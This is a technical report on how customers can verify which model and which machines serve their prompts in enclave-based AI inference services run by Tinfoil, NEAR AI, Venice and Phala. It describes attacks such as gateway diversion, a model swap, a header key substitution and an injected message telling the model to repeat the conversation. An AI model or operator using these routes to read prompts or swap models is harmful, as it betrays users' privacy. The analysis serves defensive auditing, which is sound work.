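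The configuration file also contains the command that starts the model server. In the example in Tinfoil's *Model weights*, the command makes vLLM load the folder named after the root hash and call the model "gemma-4-31b-it". An operator could give that name to any weights, but a reader can catch a false name by rebuilding the image from the Hugging Face version listed in the file and comparing root hashes. The reader can also check the command for settings that limit the context length or compress the weights as vLLM loads them, since an operator would normally put those settings there.

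For private weights, the owner can run Modelwrap and publish only the root hash. Users can then tell that they are getting the same model every time, but not which model it is.

### What the client checks and what the router does

An automated build on GitHub records the enclave's expected measurement in Sigstore, a public transparency log. Before sending a prompt, Tinfoil's client library checks the enclave's attestation against that measurement, then compares the TLS server's key with the attested one. If either check fails, the client does not send the prompt. The measured start-up code checks the GPU and stops if it is not in confidential mode, so the client does not check the GPU separately.

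The enclave requests this attestation when it boots, so a saved copy would still look valid later. However, the key comparison makes that copy useless to anyone without the enclave's private key.

These checks happen only if the client performs them. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* warns that an application calling the web interface directly skips them, although its requests still go to an enclave. The FAQ also excludes any third-party app that receives the prompt in plain text before the verified connection begins. For existing applications, Tinfoil offers a small program that runs on the user's computer, verifies the enclave, and forwards requests to it.

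The machine that the client has just verified is a gateway to the machines that run the models. Tinfoil calls it the confidential model router, and it runs in its own enclave. The router decrypts each request and picks a machine that serves the requested model. If the customer asks for "auto", it picks the model too. It also counts tokens (the units of text that models read and write) for billing. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* lists what the router sends to the company's closed-source billing system, including the token counts, the customer's API key and the name of the serving enclave, but no text from the prompt or answer. Anyone can check this list against the router's published source code. If a customer turns on web search, the search queries go to an outside company that no attestation covers.

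The router is a deployed example of the attested forwarder that checks the next machine. Before it uses a model enclave, it verifies the hardware's signature, compares the measurement with the one in the public log, and pins the enclave's TLS key. It repeats these checks periodically and whenever the key changes. Tinfoil's ordinary servers supply a list of machine names, but they cannot make the router accept a machine that fails these checks. To divert 300 of 1,000 requests to a cheap server, Tinfoil would have to publish a router or model release that does so. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry of such services, cites an audit that found no operator-controlled setting on the prompt's path, though its automated checks could not verify the router.

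According to the infrastructure page, the router's code links a model's name only to a GitHub repository. The router then accepts the latest release in that repository. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights under the same name, and the router would start using it without any change to the router's own measurement. The client would not detect the switch, because it checks only the router. The FAQ therefore slightly overstates what the design supports when it describes the link between a model's name and its weights as part of the router's attestation.

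The swap would be public because the new release has to appear in the log, but someone would have to be watching the log to notice. A customer can ask the router for its current list of model enclaves, with the release and measurement of each. A Tinfoil feature in beta lets a client accept only a particular release, but pinning the router this way does not pin the models behind it.

Each answer comes with a header naming the enclave that served it. A customer can look up that name in the router's list, but the header has no signature of its own, so it is not a receipt. When an application uses Tinfoil's second layer of encryption to pass requests through its own server, that layer covers only the body, so the server could rewrite the header.

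### Signing the model, the input and the answer together

A customer who wants to show somebody else which model produced an answer needs a record that lasts after the connection closes. Duddu and He's research system, the Trusted Model Environment (TME), produces such a record (*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, 2026). They designed it for people who don't trust one another but want a model to work on their combined data. For example, two banks could ask which kinds of suspicious activity appear on both their lists without showing each other the lists.

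TME runs the model in an Intel TDX enclave with an Nvidia H100 GPU in confidential mode. It signs a hash of the weights, then a hash of each party's input. When the answer is ready, it computes

*Hash*(system prompt, signed input hashes, signed weights hash, answer)

and signs the result together with a random number from the verifier. This is a receipt that names the model. Because it contains the earlier signed statements, nobody can later substitute another model or input without invalidating it. A party can recompute the hashes of its own question and answer. For anything it may not see, such as a private system prompt, it has to rely on a hash that the owner has published.

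The design also covers filters that change an answer after the model produces it. In TME, a second model checks each answer for private details and rewrites it if necessary. The enclave signs the verdict and the rewrite separately, each time including the signed record of the original answer. The recipient of an edited answer can therefore verify that the approved filter edited it.

### Why the enclave does not ask the hardware to sign every answer

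The simplest version would hash the weights and request a new hardware attestation for every answer. Hashing took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while the fastest of them answered a question in 1.9 seconds. TME instead hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result.

The hardware attestation is much quicker, but the program still has to wait for the platform to produce it. In the list-comparison task, attestation took about 9 to 11 milliseconds per party with two parties and 6 to 7 milliseconds with six. At those rates, a server handling 1,000 answers a second would need at least six seconds to attest each second's answers if the hardware produced attestations one at a time.

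TME can instead put the answers in a Merkle tree and have the hardware sign only the root. Suppose four lawyers, A, B, C and D, get answers in the same batch. The enclave hashes each lawyer's question and answer into one number, and the four numbers are 12, 40, 7 and 61. To combine two numbers *x* and *y*, this example uses a toy hash, the remainder of 3*x* + 5*y* after division by 97. (A real hash is 32 bytes long, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same one.)

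- A and B combine to 42, because 3 × 12 + 5 × 40 = 236, which leaves 42.
- C and D combine to 35, because 3 × 7 + 5 × 61 = 326, which leaves 35.
- These two combine to the root, 10, because 3 × 42 + 5 × 35 = 301, which leaves 10.

The hardware signs 10. Lawyer C receives that signature, D's number 61, and the combined number 42 for A and B. C hashes the question and answer to get 7, combines it with 61 to get 35, then combines 42 with 35 to get 10, which matches the signed number. If the operator had given C a different answer, one that hashes to 8, C would have gotten 25 and known something was wrong.

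C learns nothing about A's or B's answer from the number 42. C also receives D's hash, and if D's answer was yes or no, C could hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a random value to each answer before hashing prevents this. The proof grows slowly with the size of the batch, and a batch of 1,024 answers needs only ten hashes per person, or 320 bytes. But the enclave cannot compute the root until the last answer in the batch is finished, so a short answer may have to wait for its proof.

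The enclave can avoid the wait by signing records with its own key, which the hardware attests once. Signing this way took about half a millisecond per party. Duddu and He report that, for questions about a private document, measurement and attestation added 0.07 to 0.13% to the running time with hardware signatures and 0.003 to 0.005% with the enclave's own key. These percentages are small partly because TME is slow, with the privacy check alone taking 8.6 seconds per answer. Ten milliseconds would still add only about 0.5% to a bare 1.9-second answer. The tests used small models on a single GPU, and the overheads were measured with two to six parties, so they don't show how the system would perform under heavy traffic.

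### The right weights and the right answer

Modelwrap shows that an enclave cannot read the wrong data from its model disk, but not that the enclave used the data it read. A program could load the correct weights, forward every prompt to a cheaper server, and still pass Modelwrap's check. With Tinfoil, the evidence against this comes from the rest of the measured software. The client connects to the router, the router connects to the model enclave, and anyone can read the code at both ends to see that it passes the prompt to vLLM and returns its output. This is good evidence while the connection lasts, but the customer keeps no signed record linking a particular answer to particular weights.

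TME's receipt does tie an answer to particular model weights, and a regulator could check it a year later. But like any receipt, it is only as reliable as the measured program, because the signing script hashes whatever answer the program gives it and adds the weights hash it computed at start-up. Outsiders cannot yet read that program, because Duddu and He plan to release their code when the paper is published.

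Even if the code works as described, neither system covers changes made to the text before encryption, such as instructions that the research app's server added to the lawyer's question. TME signs the system prompt separately, but it would treat any words the app added to the question as part of the question.

Neither system shows that the model server works properly. A bug in vLLM's GPU code, or a mistake in how it formats a conversation for the model, can spoil the answers even when every weight is correct. The attestation would still be valid, because it accurately identifies the faulty version. An audit that infers the model from its outputs is more likely to detect the problem, since it examines the answers themselves. Once somebody has found the bug, people can use Tinfoil's public configuration files to work out which releases contained it.

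## NEAR AI: a model swapped behind an attested gateway

Tinfoil's router follows the latest release behind a model's name, so a client that checks only the router could receive a different model without noticing. A swap did happen on the live service of NEAR AI, which also sells access to open models in enclaves through an attested gateway. On 5 May 2026, a client requested DeepSeek-V3.1, and the service offered Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a different company's model, without notifying the client. The client noticed because it compared the offered model's name with the one it had requested.

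### Evidence for the gateway and for the model machine

NEAR AI's *Don't Trust. Verify* describes two layers: gateways on Intel TDX, and machines with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. The gateway passes each request to a machine that runs the model. A client can ask for an attestation of each layer.

NEAR AI publishes tools that check both the gateway and the model machine. For the gateway, they check Intel's signature, the client's random number, and the hash of the deployment file, which lists the containers (packaged programs) that the machine runs and their settings. The client can also compare the gateway's attested TLS certificate with the one on the live connection. For the model machine, the tools also check Nvidia's verdict on the GPU and that the attestation covers the key the machine uses to sign its answers. To hide the prompt from the gateway, a client can encrypt it to the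 model machine's attested key.

Several machines may serve the same model, each with its own signing key, so an attestation fetched through a load balancer may describe a different machine from the one that answered. NEAR AI's tool gets around this by starting from the answer:

1. The client sends its request and receives an answer.
2. It fetches a signature over the hashes of the request and the answer, and compares both hashes with its own.
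3. It works out from the signature which key signed it.
4. It asks for a fresh attestation of that key. The load balancer passes the question to every machine, and only the one that holds the key replies with evidence.
5. It checks that evidence as before.

The signature is a receipt, so it would expose the gateway that diverts 300 of 1,000 requests to an unprotected server.

However, the user still has to decide whether the deployment file is the right one for DeepSeek-V3.1. The tool prints the file and confirms that its hash matches the measurement. It also looks up each container in Sigstore, the public log that Tinfoil uses, but only to see whether a record exists. NEAR AI says the tool verifies the "exact model version", but the steps it describes would cover the weights only if the containers include them or the deployment file specifies their hash, as Tinfoil's configuration file does.

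### A gateway that accepted any up-to-date machine

Until spring 2026, according to *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry by Andrew Miller, a researcher who reviews such services, the gateway looked up its model machines at an address that the operator could rewrite. The gateway's attestation could not reveal a change to the list of machines, because the gateway ran the same measured code whichever list it received. Whoever controlled the address could therefore add their own machine and read any prompt sent to it that the client had not encrypted all the way to the model machine.

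NEAR AI removed the address in a series of code changes in March and April. The gateway now checks each machine's Intel and Nvidia evidence before using that machine. But the operator had left the list of permitted deployment files empty, so the gateway still accepted any TDX machine with current security updates. An attested program that only forwards prompts to a cheap server could pass.

Filling in the list would help only if the gateway also checked the operating system. TDX keeps a running hash of events after start-up, such as the loading of a deployment file. Each event changes the stored value to

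*new value* = *Hash*(*old value*, *event*)

and a verifier replays the log of events to see whether it arrives at the same value. The software inside the VM supplies those events, though, so a malicious operating system could supply an honest machine's events and then run something else. *bitrouter-attestation*, the source code of a client for NEAR AI, therefore compares four more registers with known values. These cover the firmware and the base system, and the machine fills them before the operating system has a chance to lie.

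### The request of 5 May

A client called hermes-agent, an AI agent program, caught the substitution in one of its versions. That version requests an attestation of the machine that will run the model, compares the model name that comes with the attestation to the one the user requested, and fails closed if they differ. The user had requested DeepSeek-V3.1, but the name that came with the attestation was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

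Miller gives no cause for the mismatch in the registry, and the mismatch alone is not evidence of intent. NEAR AI could have retired the old model and pointed its name at a replacement. The gateway's NEAR AI model list contains aliases (alternative names for one model), although its examples differ only in spelling. A routing mistake or a deliberate swap to save money would have looked the same to the client. The gateway could also refuse a name it did not recognize. In the registry's tests, requests for other models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Llama 4 Scout, returned an error.

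Prices don't settle it either. An earlier NEAR AI price list had DeepSeek V3.1 at $1 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, while the gateway's list has the Qwen model at $0.40 and $3.20. A 20,000-token contract with a 1,000-token answer would cost 2.25 cents on DeepSeek and 1.12 cents on Qwen. A 500-token question with a 2,000-token answer would cost 0.55 cents on DeepSeek and 0.66 cents on Qwen. These are customer prices, so they are weak evidence of what each model cost NEAR AI to run, and the registry doesn't record what NEAR AI charged for the request.

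The name comparison worked because the service reported the true name. In the bitrouter code, the name is an ordinary field in the report, whereas the hardware signs the measurement, the signing key and the random number. An operator who wanted to hide a swap could try writing "DeepSeek-V3.1" in that field. To guard against this, hermes-agent also pins the software that belongs to each model:

- the identifier of the deployed application, and the hashes of its permitted deployment files
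- the hash of the operating system image
- the public key of the service that manages the machines' keys
- the name, version and hash of each further deployment file that the machine loads after it starts

A machine running Qwen but labeled as DeepSeek would then present the wrong deployment file, and the client would reject it. The client has to store its own copy of the third item because NEAR AI had left blank the fields on Base, a public blockchain, where clients could otherwise look up the key service.

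The bitrouter client also ignores any attestation whose model name differs from the requested one, and it expects the signature on each answer to cover the model name as well as the two hashes. If the name comes from the machine's measured settings, the operator can't change it without changing the measurement, but if the machine copies it from the request, the name proves nothing about the model. The client's list of approved software is shared across models, so a machine approved for one model could be accepted for another unless the user sets up a separate list for each.

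The client caches a successful check for ten minutes. If the backend is swapped for a new machine in that time, verification still fails because the client has not checked the new machine's key. But the client discovers this only when it verifies the answer, after the new machine has received the prompt.

*Teep* (2026), a program that runs on the user's computer, can bypass the gateway by connecting directly to NEAR AI's model machines. If the user prefers the gateway, Teep makes 13 additional checks on it. Teep has a separate check for measured weights, but it blocks a request only when a check that it enforces fails, and its documentation describes some failures as known limitations. A user has to read the full report to see whether the weights check is among those failures.

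Most people will never run such a program. Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* describes a first version of its browser assistant in which Brave checked NEAR AI's attestation for DeepSeek V3.1 and showed the user a green label. Users of that version had to trust Brave to make the right comparisons.

In August, NEAR AI (2026) added checks by Intel Trust Authority, an Intel service that verifies the evidence and signs a token with the result. Customers no longer have to rely on NEAR AI's own verdict about its hardware. But as NEAR AI describes it, the token shows that a workload runs in a genuine TDX machine whose firmware and other trusted components match Intel's reference values. Such a machine could get a token whether it was running DeepSeek or Qwen.

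### What the public registry measures

Miller's registry runs some of these checks for people who don't run a client. Every day at 13:17 UTC, a script requests attestations from several providers, checks them, and publishes the results with the code and data. Each model has a row, with columns for the random number, Intel's signature, the signing key, the GPU and the deployment file. Another column, "backend attested", covers the machine behind a gateway.

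None of the 22 rows in the May 2026 results passed the backend check. Four NEAR AI models passed every check except that one, and the other two returned errors. The registry doesn't record why the four failed, but the empty list of permitted software is a plausible reason.

Only one row was green overall, and it was for a Venice model whose backend had also failed, even though a row is supposed to be green only if it passes every required check. All six Tinfoil rows were blank because the script obtained no usable evidence, yet Tinfoil received one of the registry's two better ratings. A failed row can mean that the service has a gap, that it was down, or that the script can't interpret its evidence. A passed row covers only the script's own request, so the gateway in the earlier example would pass by sending that request to a real enclave and other customers' requests elsewhere.

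Reviewers assign the ratings by reading the code and working through a checklist, separately from the daily results. They check whether anyone can rebuild the measured code, whether upgrades are public and announced in advance, and whether the operator has a back door. A service that falls short on these is at Stage 0. NEAR AI reached Stage 1, but only for someone using a client like hermes-agent. NEAR AI publishes each change of deployment file on Base, and the client refuses the new file until somebody has reviewed it and added it to its list of accepted files. Without such a client, a user can still see the published changes, but nothing blocks an unreviewed file.

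The service's security therefore depends partly on the reviewers. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July, dozens in all. The only professional review Miller knows of is a 2025 audit of dstack, the open-source software on which NEAR AI builds its enclaves. Approved code can still have security flaws, and in November an attacker ran code on one of the attested machines, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026).

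### Judging the model from its answers

A customer can also look for a swapped model without using the attestation, by studying the answers, because a different or compressed model should leave traces in the text. This needs no enclave or cooperation from the provider, so it works on ordinary services too.

The traces are hard to interpret because honest providers also change the text. Some set a higher temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often. Others penalize repetition or add a system prompt, usually without documenting it. A provider that swaps the model for only one answer in ten also leaves the other nine unaffected.

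*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is a test for this kind of partial substitution. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, and runs that model locally to see how surprising it finds each answer. The surprise of a word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. For each answer the test computes

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / √(total variance)

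Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. An answer that came from this model would use the less likely word three times on average, and a count of three gives *z* = 0. A count of seven gives 2.4, and a count of eight gives 3.04.

The test then allows for honest differences in settings. A higher temperature makes the whole batch more surprising, so the test tries 151 temperatures and keeps the one at which the scores add up closest to zero. A few answers from another model will still stand out after this adjustment, so the test counts the answers that score above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than the auditor would expect from an honest provider.

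To find that limit, Mei and colleagues ran the advertised model under 16 to 19 honest configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that only about 5% of honest batches would exceed. They set the limit at the highest of these counts, which was between five and eight answers out of 200. Without the temperature step, the limit had to be so high that the test caught nothing in three of their four settings.

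They tried it on 26 honest services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. No service was flagged in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. They then mixed in real answers from cheaper or older models. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. These are the chances of catching a provider of Qwen3.8-27B that replaces 10% of its answers:

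| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an older sibling with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The test is good at catching a model from another family, such as the one NEAR AI's client encountered, though the researchers tried substitution rates only up to 25%, not a complete swap. It is much less reliable at catching the previous release of the same model. In the last row, with long answers, the detection rate never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests or a substitution rate of 25%. A provider that is slow to upgrade some of its machines could serve a similar mix of old and new releases.

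Mei and colleagues also ran two earlier tests. One compares samples of text from the service with samples from the real model, and the other ranks each answer among locally generated ones. With the same honest configurations and 200 requests, neither test ever detected a 10% substitution in short answers. Mei and colleagues had to adapt both tests to fit the comparison, which may have weakened them. In a further trial, a version of the first test closer to its original form also detected no substitution at rates up to 25%.

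The audits also have trouble detecting compressed weights. On short answers, at most 1.3% of audits flagged services that stored the weights in four bits, a heavy form of compression. On long answers, the rate stayed at zero for Qwen but ranged from 2% to 53% for Gemma, and the service flagged at 53% also added its own system prompt.

The result depends on whether the auditor has accounted for every setting an honest provider might use. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of their configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits on short answers. Repeated audits also increase the risk of a false alarm. At the worst rate of 6.9%, a provider that faces twelve independent audits a year has a 58% chance of at least one false accusation. For most of the services, the rate was below 1%.

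### Which problems each method catches

The two methods fail in different places. The middle column of the table below applies to a client that pins reviewed software for each model, including the weights, and verifies the signature on every answer.

| What happened | Pinning client | API-TAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Another model answered from a genuine enclave | Refuses | Usually flags it, given a few hundred answers |
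| The right model answered from an unprotected server | Refuses | Finds nothing, because the text is the same |
| The provider compressed the weights | Refuses | Mostly misses it in short answers |
| Approved software added its own system prompt | Accepts | Flagged the one such Qwen service in 79% to 99% of audits |
| Approved software has a bug that spoils the answers | Accepts | May flag it |

In the second row, someone else may be reading the contract. In the last two rows, the customer gets output that differs from what the advertised model would normally produce.

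Attestation and API-TAIL also differ in what they can show about a single answer. The client on 5 May needed only one attestation to detect that it was about to use the wrong model, and it could stop before sending the prompt. API-TAIL tests a batch after the provider has seen everything in it. A lawyer worried about one answer would learn only that some of the 200 probably came from another model, since even answers from the right model occasionally score above 3.

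One practical advantage of output audits is that the provider may not recognize them. API-TAIL uses ordinary prompts and needs each answer only once, so in principle a customer could run it on saved traffic instead of sending test requests. A gateway that works correctly only when someone requests an attestation would then have no way to detect the audit. This method works only for models whose weights the auditor can download.

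## Venice and Phala: a reseller in front of an attested gateway, and receipts for each request

NEAR AI runs both its gateway and its model machines, so its customers deal with one company. Venice, an AI service that markets itself on privacy, resells models that other companies run in enclaves, which adds Venice's own servers to the serving path. On 18 March 2026, Venice launched two enclave modes operated by NEAR AI and Phala, according to *Venice AI Now Offers End-to-End Encrypted Inference via Hardware Enclaves*. Phala rents out enclaves and sells access to AI models through an attested gateway.

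In August 2026 the programmer Juraj Bednar traced what happens to a Venice request on the Phala route. As Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, describes it, the request passes through four groups of machines:

1. Venice's servers check the customer's API key, count usage and forward the request.
2. A gateway, in an enclave that Phala operates, decrypts it.
3. An inference router, in another enclave, chooses a machine for the model.
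4. A GPU node runs the model.

### What Venice can read

In Venice's TEE mode, Venice receives the prompt in plain text and passes it on to an enclave, according to its developer documentation, *TEE & E2EE Models*. In E2EE (end-to-end encryption) mode, the client encrypts the prompt before sending it to Venice. The client's software determines which mode applies, regardless of the model's name. For example, Venice's first example sends an unencrypted request to a model named "e2ee-qwen3-6-35b-a3b".

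For E2EE, the client asks Venice for the enclave's attestation, takes a public key from it, and uses that key to agree on a secret with the enclave. An example with small numbers shows why Venice can carry the message but can't read it. The numbers 5 and 23 are public. The enclave picks a secret, 3, and publishes the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. The client picks its own secret, 7, and computes the remainder of 10⁷ divided by 23, which is 14. It derives an encryption key from 14, encrypts the message, and sends it along with the remainder of 5⁷ divided by 23, which is 17. The enclave computes the remainder of 17³ divided by 23, which is also 14, and derives the same key. Venice sees only 10, 17 and the encrypted message. With real key sizes (and elliptic curves in place of powers), nobody can feasibly work out the shared secret from the two public values.

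Encrypting the prompt protects it only if the public key came from the enclave. Venice delivers the attestation, so a dishonest Venice could substitute its own public key and read everything. The client can rule that out by checking Intel's signature on the attestation and confirming that the signed data covers the key. The complete sample programs in Venice's guide don't do this. They accept the key if Venice's server reports that verification succeeded and returns the client's random number, and Venice could fake both. The guide later tells developers to do the full check in production. Bednar's program, venice-e2ee-proxy, does it on the user's computer.

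In May, *Is private inference real yet?* reported that Venice's published instructions for AI agents named the wrong encryption protocol, linked to a missing page and left out the standard verification steps. An agent that followed them would trust the first key it received.

Another gap in the sample code is that it encrypts the user's messages and the system prompt but leaves the model's earlier answers unencrypted. Chat clients usually resend the whole conversation with each new question. If the lawyer asked a second question, a research app copied from the sample would send Venice the first answer about the contract in plain text. Definitions of the tools a model may call are also sent unencrypted.

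In E2EE mode, Venice removes two stages from the serving path by turning off web search, which would leak the prompt's content, and adding no system prompt of its own.

### How one attested machine checks the next

Venice's "end-to-end" encryption ends at Phala's gateway, which needs the plain text to forward the request. The gateway can therefore read the text, although the term suggests that only the user and the model can. A series of checks protects the rest of the path, with each machine checking the next.

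The client verifies only the gateway. The client relies on the gateway's code to verify the inference router and tie the TLS connection to the router's attested key, as Tinfoil's router does with its model enclaves.

Phala's gateway also signs a receipt for each request, which the customer can examine later. The receipt contains the result of the check and a hash of the router's attestation. Bednar, posting on the social network Nostr as Juraj (2026), reported downloading that attestation and verifying it against Intel's certificates himself. He found no problems up to and including the second hop, from the gateway to the router.

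| Machine | What it can read in E2EE mode | Who checks it | Weak point in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice's servers | Account, model choice, tool definitions, encrypted messages | Nobody | Can change whatever travels outside the encryption |
| Phala's gateway | Prompt and answer | The client | Possible administrator login, code built at start-up |
| Inference router | Prompt and answer | The gateway | On Venice's route, a failed check did not stop the request |
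| GPU node | Prompt and answer | Machines the client never contacts | Nobody had measured the serving software |

As with Apple's proxy nodes, an intruder who controls the gateway could skip the next check. Here the intruder could also write a false statement about the router into the receipt. The client therefore needs good evidence about the gateway more than about any other machine, and most of Bednar's findings are about the gateway.

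### What Bednar found in August

Bednar did the audit over a few days while improving his proxy. He used the AI model Qwen 3.8-Max and planned to verify the results with Claude Opus 5. He has an interest in Venice because his proxy is useful only if people use the service, but his findings are mostly unflattering to it.

The first gap Bednar lists concerns the administrator's login. A script that runs when the gateway boots can install an SSH key for root, which would let the key's holder log in with full control and read every prompt. The attestation covers the script, but the key would arrive as an encrypted secret, so the measurement is the same whether or not someone supplied one. Bednar found that a customer cannot tell whether Phala has installed a key, though he did not find that it had.

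In May, *Is private inference real yet?* had already reported the same mechanism on the machines behind every Phala model sold through RedPill, a service that offers models from several enclave operators. Those machines ran a development version of the operating system with remote login enabled. The production version disables login, and the operator could have switched to it without changing the deployment files. zkSecurity's *Phala dstack*, a 2025 audit of the underlying open-source software, reviewed the production version's hardening and how it differed from the development version. Customers whose prompts ran on the development version did not get that hardening. Bednar found a development image on the gateway too. Nobody had published that image, so outsiders could not rebuild it and see what started up.

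The gateway also compiled its program each time it started. According to the code's documentation, Dstack-TEE's *Private AI Gateway*, a small launcher downloads one exact version of the source and builds it inside the enclave. The measurement fixes that version, so a reviewer knows which code to read. But compilers can reuse pieces they compiled earlier, and Bednar found that the gateway kept those pieces in an unmeasured cache. Someone able to alter the cache could change the running program without changing the measurement. Bednar called this "attested recipe, not attested binary". A reproducible build, with the finished program included in the measurement, would close this gap.

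The remaining problems concern what happens after the gateway has the plain text:

- On the domain that carried Venice's traffic, the gateway did not fail closed. If the router's attestation failed, the gateway noted this in the receipt and sent the prompt anyway. It had an option to refuse instead, but Venice's API rejected requests that asked for it.
- Nobody had measured the serving software on the GPU node, so no attestation ruled out a program that writes prompts to a log.
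- The gateway's measured settings allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose fragments of requests that had failed.
- The gateway did not publish the random number it had sent to the router. A customer who downloaded the router's attestation could not show that it was fresh and not a recording.

The first of these matters most for establishing which backend served a request. If 300 out of 1,000 requests reached a machine that fails the check, the customer would have 300 signed records of the failure. That is far better than the silent diversion in the original example, but the wrong machine would already have received 300 prompts.

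Verification of the GPU hop is weaker than Bednar describes. Bednar writes that the call to the GPU is verified to reach a genuine Nvidia chip and not a logging proxy, but Phala's *TCB and Claims* warns that a GPU attestation does not by itself establish the serving software, the weights, or the link between the GPU and the processor that feeds it. A machine with a genuine GPU can still run a program that logs every prompt.

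Bednar left the model's weights off his list of confidentiality problems, reasoning that a swapped model gives worse answers but leaks nothing. That is reasonable for someone who only wants privacy. But a customer who paid for a particular model needs to know which model answered, and nothing on this path confirms that, because the weights are not measured.

He concluded that Venice could not read prompts, but that Phala could if somebody had installed the login key or if the GPU node kept logs. When Phala announced its partnership with Venice, it had said that neither its node operators nor Venice could see the data. The audit gives customers no way to confirm the claim about Phala, and the claim about Venice came into doubt in November.

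### A key outside the encryption

The enclave also encrypts its answer, using a public key from the client. In Venice's protocol, the client sends this key in a header, a line of plain text that accompanies the encrypted messages. Venice's server rewrites the header on every request in normal operation. A security researcher known as KTibow, who traces which companies serve the models that others resell, pointed out the consequence, and Miller reported it that month.

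Anyone who controls Venice's servers could put their own key in the header. The gateway would then encrypt the answer to that key. They could read the answer, encrypt it again to the user's real key and pass it on, and the user would receive a normal answer. The client's check of the gateway would still succeed, because the gateway is genuine and works as programmed.

KTibow argued that the prompt was exposed too, since Venice or Phala could inject an instruction for the model to repeat the conversation. The documented format encrypts each message separately, to a public key that anyone can use. Nobody can alter an encrypted message without detection, but nothing ties the messages of one conversation to each other or to the key used to encrypt the answer, so the gateway would treat an added message that is validly encrypted as part of the conversation.

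The client could fix this by encrypting the answer key and binding it to the complete list of messages, so that the gateway rejects a request if anyone changes either. Checking receipts would help less. A receipt might show that the gateway had received a message the user never sent, but only after somebody else had the answer.

According to Miller, volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March and missed the flaw. Miller did one of those reviews and Bednar did two. Nearly all the gaps Bednar listed in August concern where the prompt goes and who could read it there. A reviewer who follows the prompt from the client to the GPU can easily give less thought to the key used for the response. NEAR AI designed the format, and Phala had kept it as a legacy option. In late November, Venice still told clients in its guide to send the key as a header.

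### Demanding a verified backend

Phala also sells direct access to its gateway. There, a customer can require attested routing by setting the "aci_verified" field to true in the request. (ACI stands for Attested Confidential Inference, the protocol the gateway implements.) The gateway may then forward the prompt only to a backend it has verified, over a connection tied to that backend's key. Venice's API rejected the same demand in August.

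The protection was optional when Phala introduced it. In July, Phala's *Attested Routing* stated that requests had no attestation constraint by default. The gateway still verified its confidential backends and signed receipts, but it could send a request without the field to a provider that had no attestation. A customer who verified the gateway and did everything else correctly could still have the prompt sent to an ordinary server.

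By early December, Phala had changed this on its own endpoint, where the gateway now requires a verified backend for every request, even if the client omits the field or sets it to false. On endpoints where verification is optional, a request that omits the field can still go to an unverified backend. Phala states the stricter rule for one endpoint, and Bednar had found enforcement off on the domain that Venice used, so Venice customers cannot assume that the rule protects them.

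The constraint's effect is clearest when backends fail. Suppose a gateway offers a model on three backends. A and B run in enclaves, and C is an ordinary server that is cheap and idle. The lawyer's request goes to A, which has crashed. The gateway tries B, but B's attestation no longer passes. Without the constraint, the gateway could fall back to C and the lawyer would get an answer. The constraint makes the gateway check each fallback separately and exclude C, so the lawyer gets error 503 and the contract has not left the gateway.

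So the customer gives up some availability, and may notice the loss with only a few verified backends. A model can appear in Phala's catalog of confidential models and still return a 503, because the catalog lists what each model is supposed to support, while the constraint applies to the machines running at that moment. The field also doesn't specify which verified backend is an acceptable substitute. Contracts that govern fallback cover that separately.

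A customer who wants a particular backend can pin the request to a session. A session is Phala's record of one verified connection, and it contains the backend's address and key, the evidence the gateway checked, and an expiry time. The customer lists one or more session numbers in the request, and the gateway refuses the request if none of them matches a currently verified connection. In July this refusal also returned error 503. It now returns error 412, so the client can tell a missing session from a lack of any verified backend. Phala recommends taking the session number from the receipt for an earlier answer, since that session has already served the customer.

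Pins go stale quickly. In July, each new verification produced a new session number. The gateway can now keep the old number if the session has not expired and the verified material is equivalent, but a changed key still breaks the pin. The client must then review the new sessions and approve one before retrying. A client that automatically approves every new session gains little from pinning beyond the basic constraint.

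The gateway keeps a successful attestation result for a short time and renews it in the background, instead of repeating the whole check for each request. Unlike the NEAR AI client with its ten-minute cache, it compares the backend's key with the verified one on every connection before sending anything. If the keys differ, it verifies the backend again and retries, and if that fails, it refuses the request. A replacement machine with a new key therefore receives no data until it has passed verification. However, if a machine's key stayed the same but its evidence became unacceptable, for instance because Intel had published a security update, the gateway would keep using it for a short period because of the cache.

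Phala's gateway also rejects invalid values in the field instead of treating the constraint as absent, which would let a typing mistake leave a request unprotected. It returns an error if a client writes "yes" where it expects true, or provides an empty list of sessions. It also rejects a request that names sessions but sets "aci_verified" to false, and one that uses an older header for the same purpose.

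A verified backend can still keep the text. Zero data retention is a separate field, and Phala warns that serving a model only from enclaves does not imply it.

### Checking one receipt

Suppose the lawyer's app sends the contract straight to Phala and gets a list of risky clauses back. The response comes with a receipt number. Phala's *Receipt* includes a sample receipt, and Phala's *Verify a Response* sets out the checks. With the sample's values, they go like this:

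1. Before sending the contract, the app sends the gateway a random number and verifies the attestation that comes back. The attestation covers a hash of the gateway's list of public keys, which in the sample begins 3eff0836. The app checks that the list has not expired and that the TLS connection uses a key from it.
2. After the answer arrives, the app downloads the receipt. It contains the hash 3eff0836 again and the name of one signing key from the list. The app removes the signature, puts the remaining fields in a standard order so that the bytes come out the same on every computer, and verifies the signature with that key. This rules out a receipt that somebody else made up.
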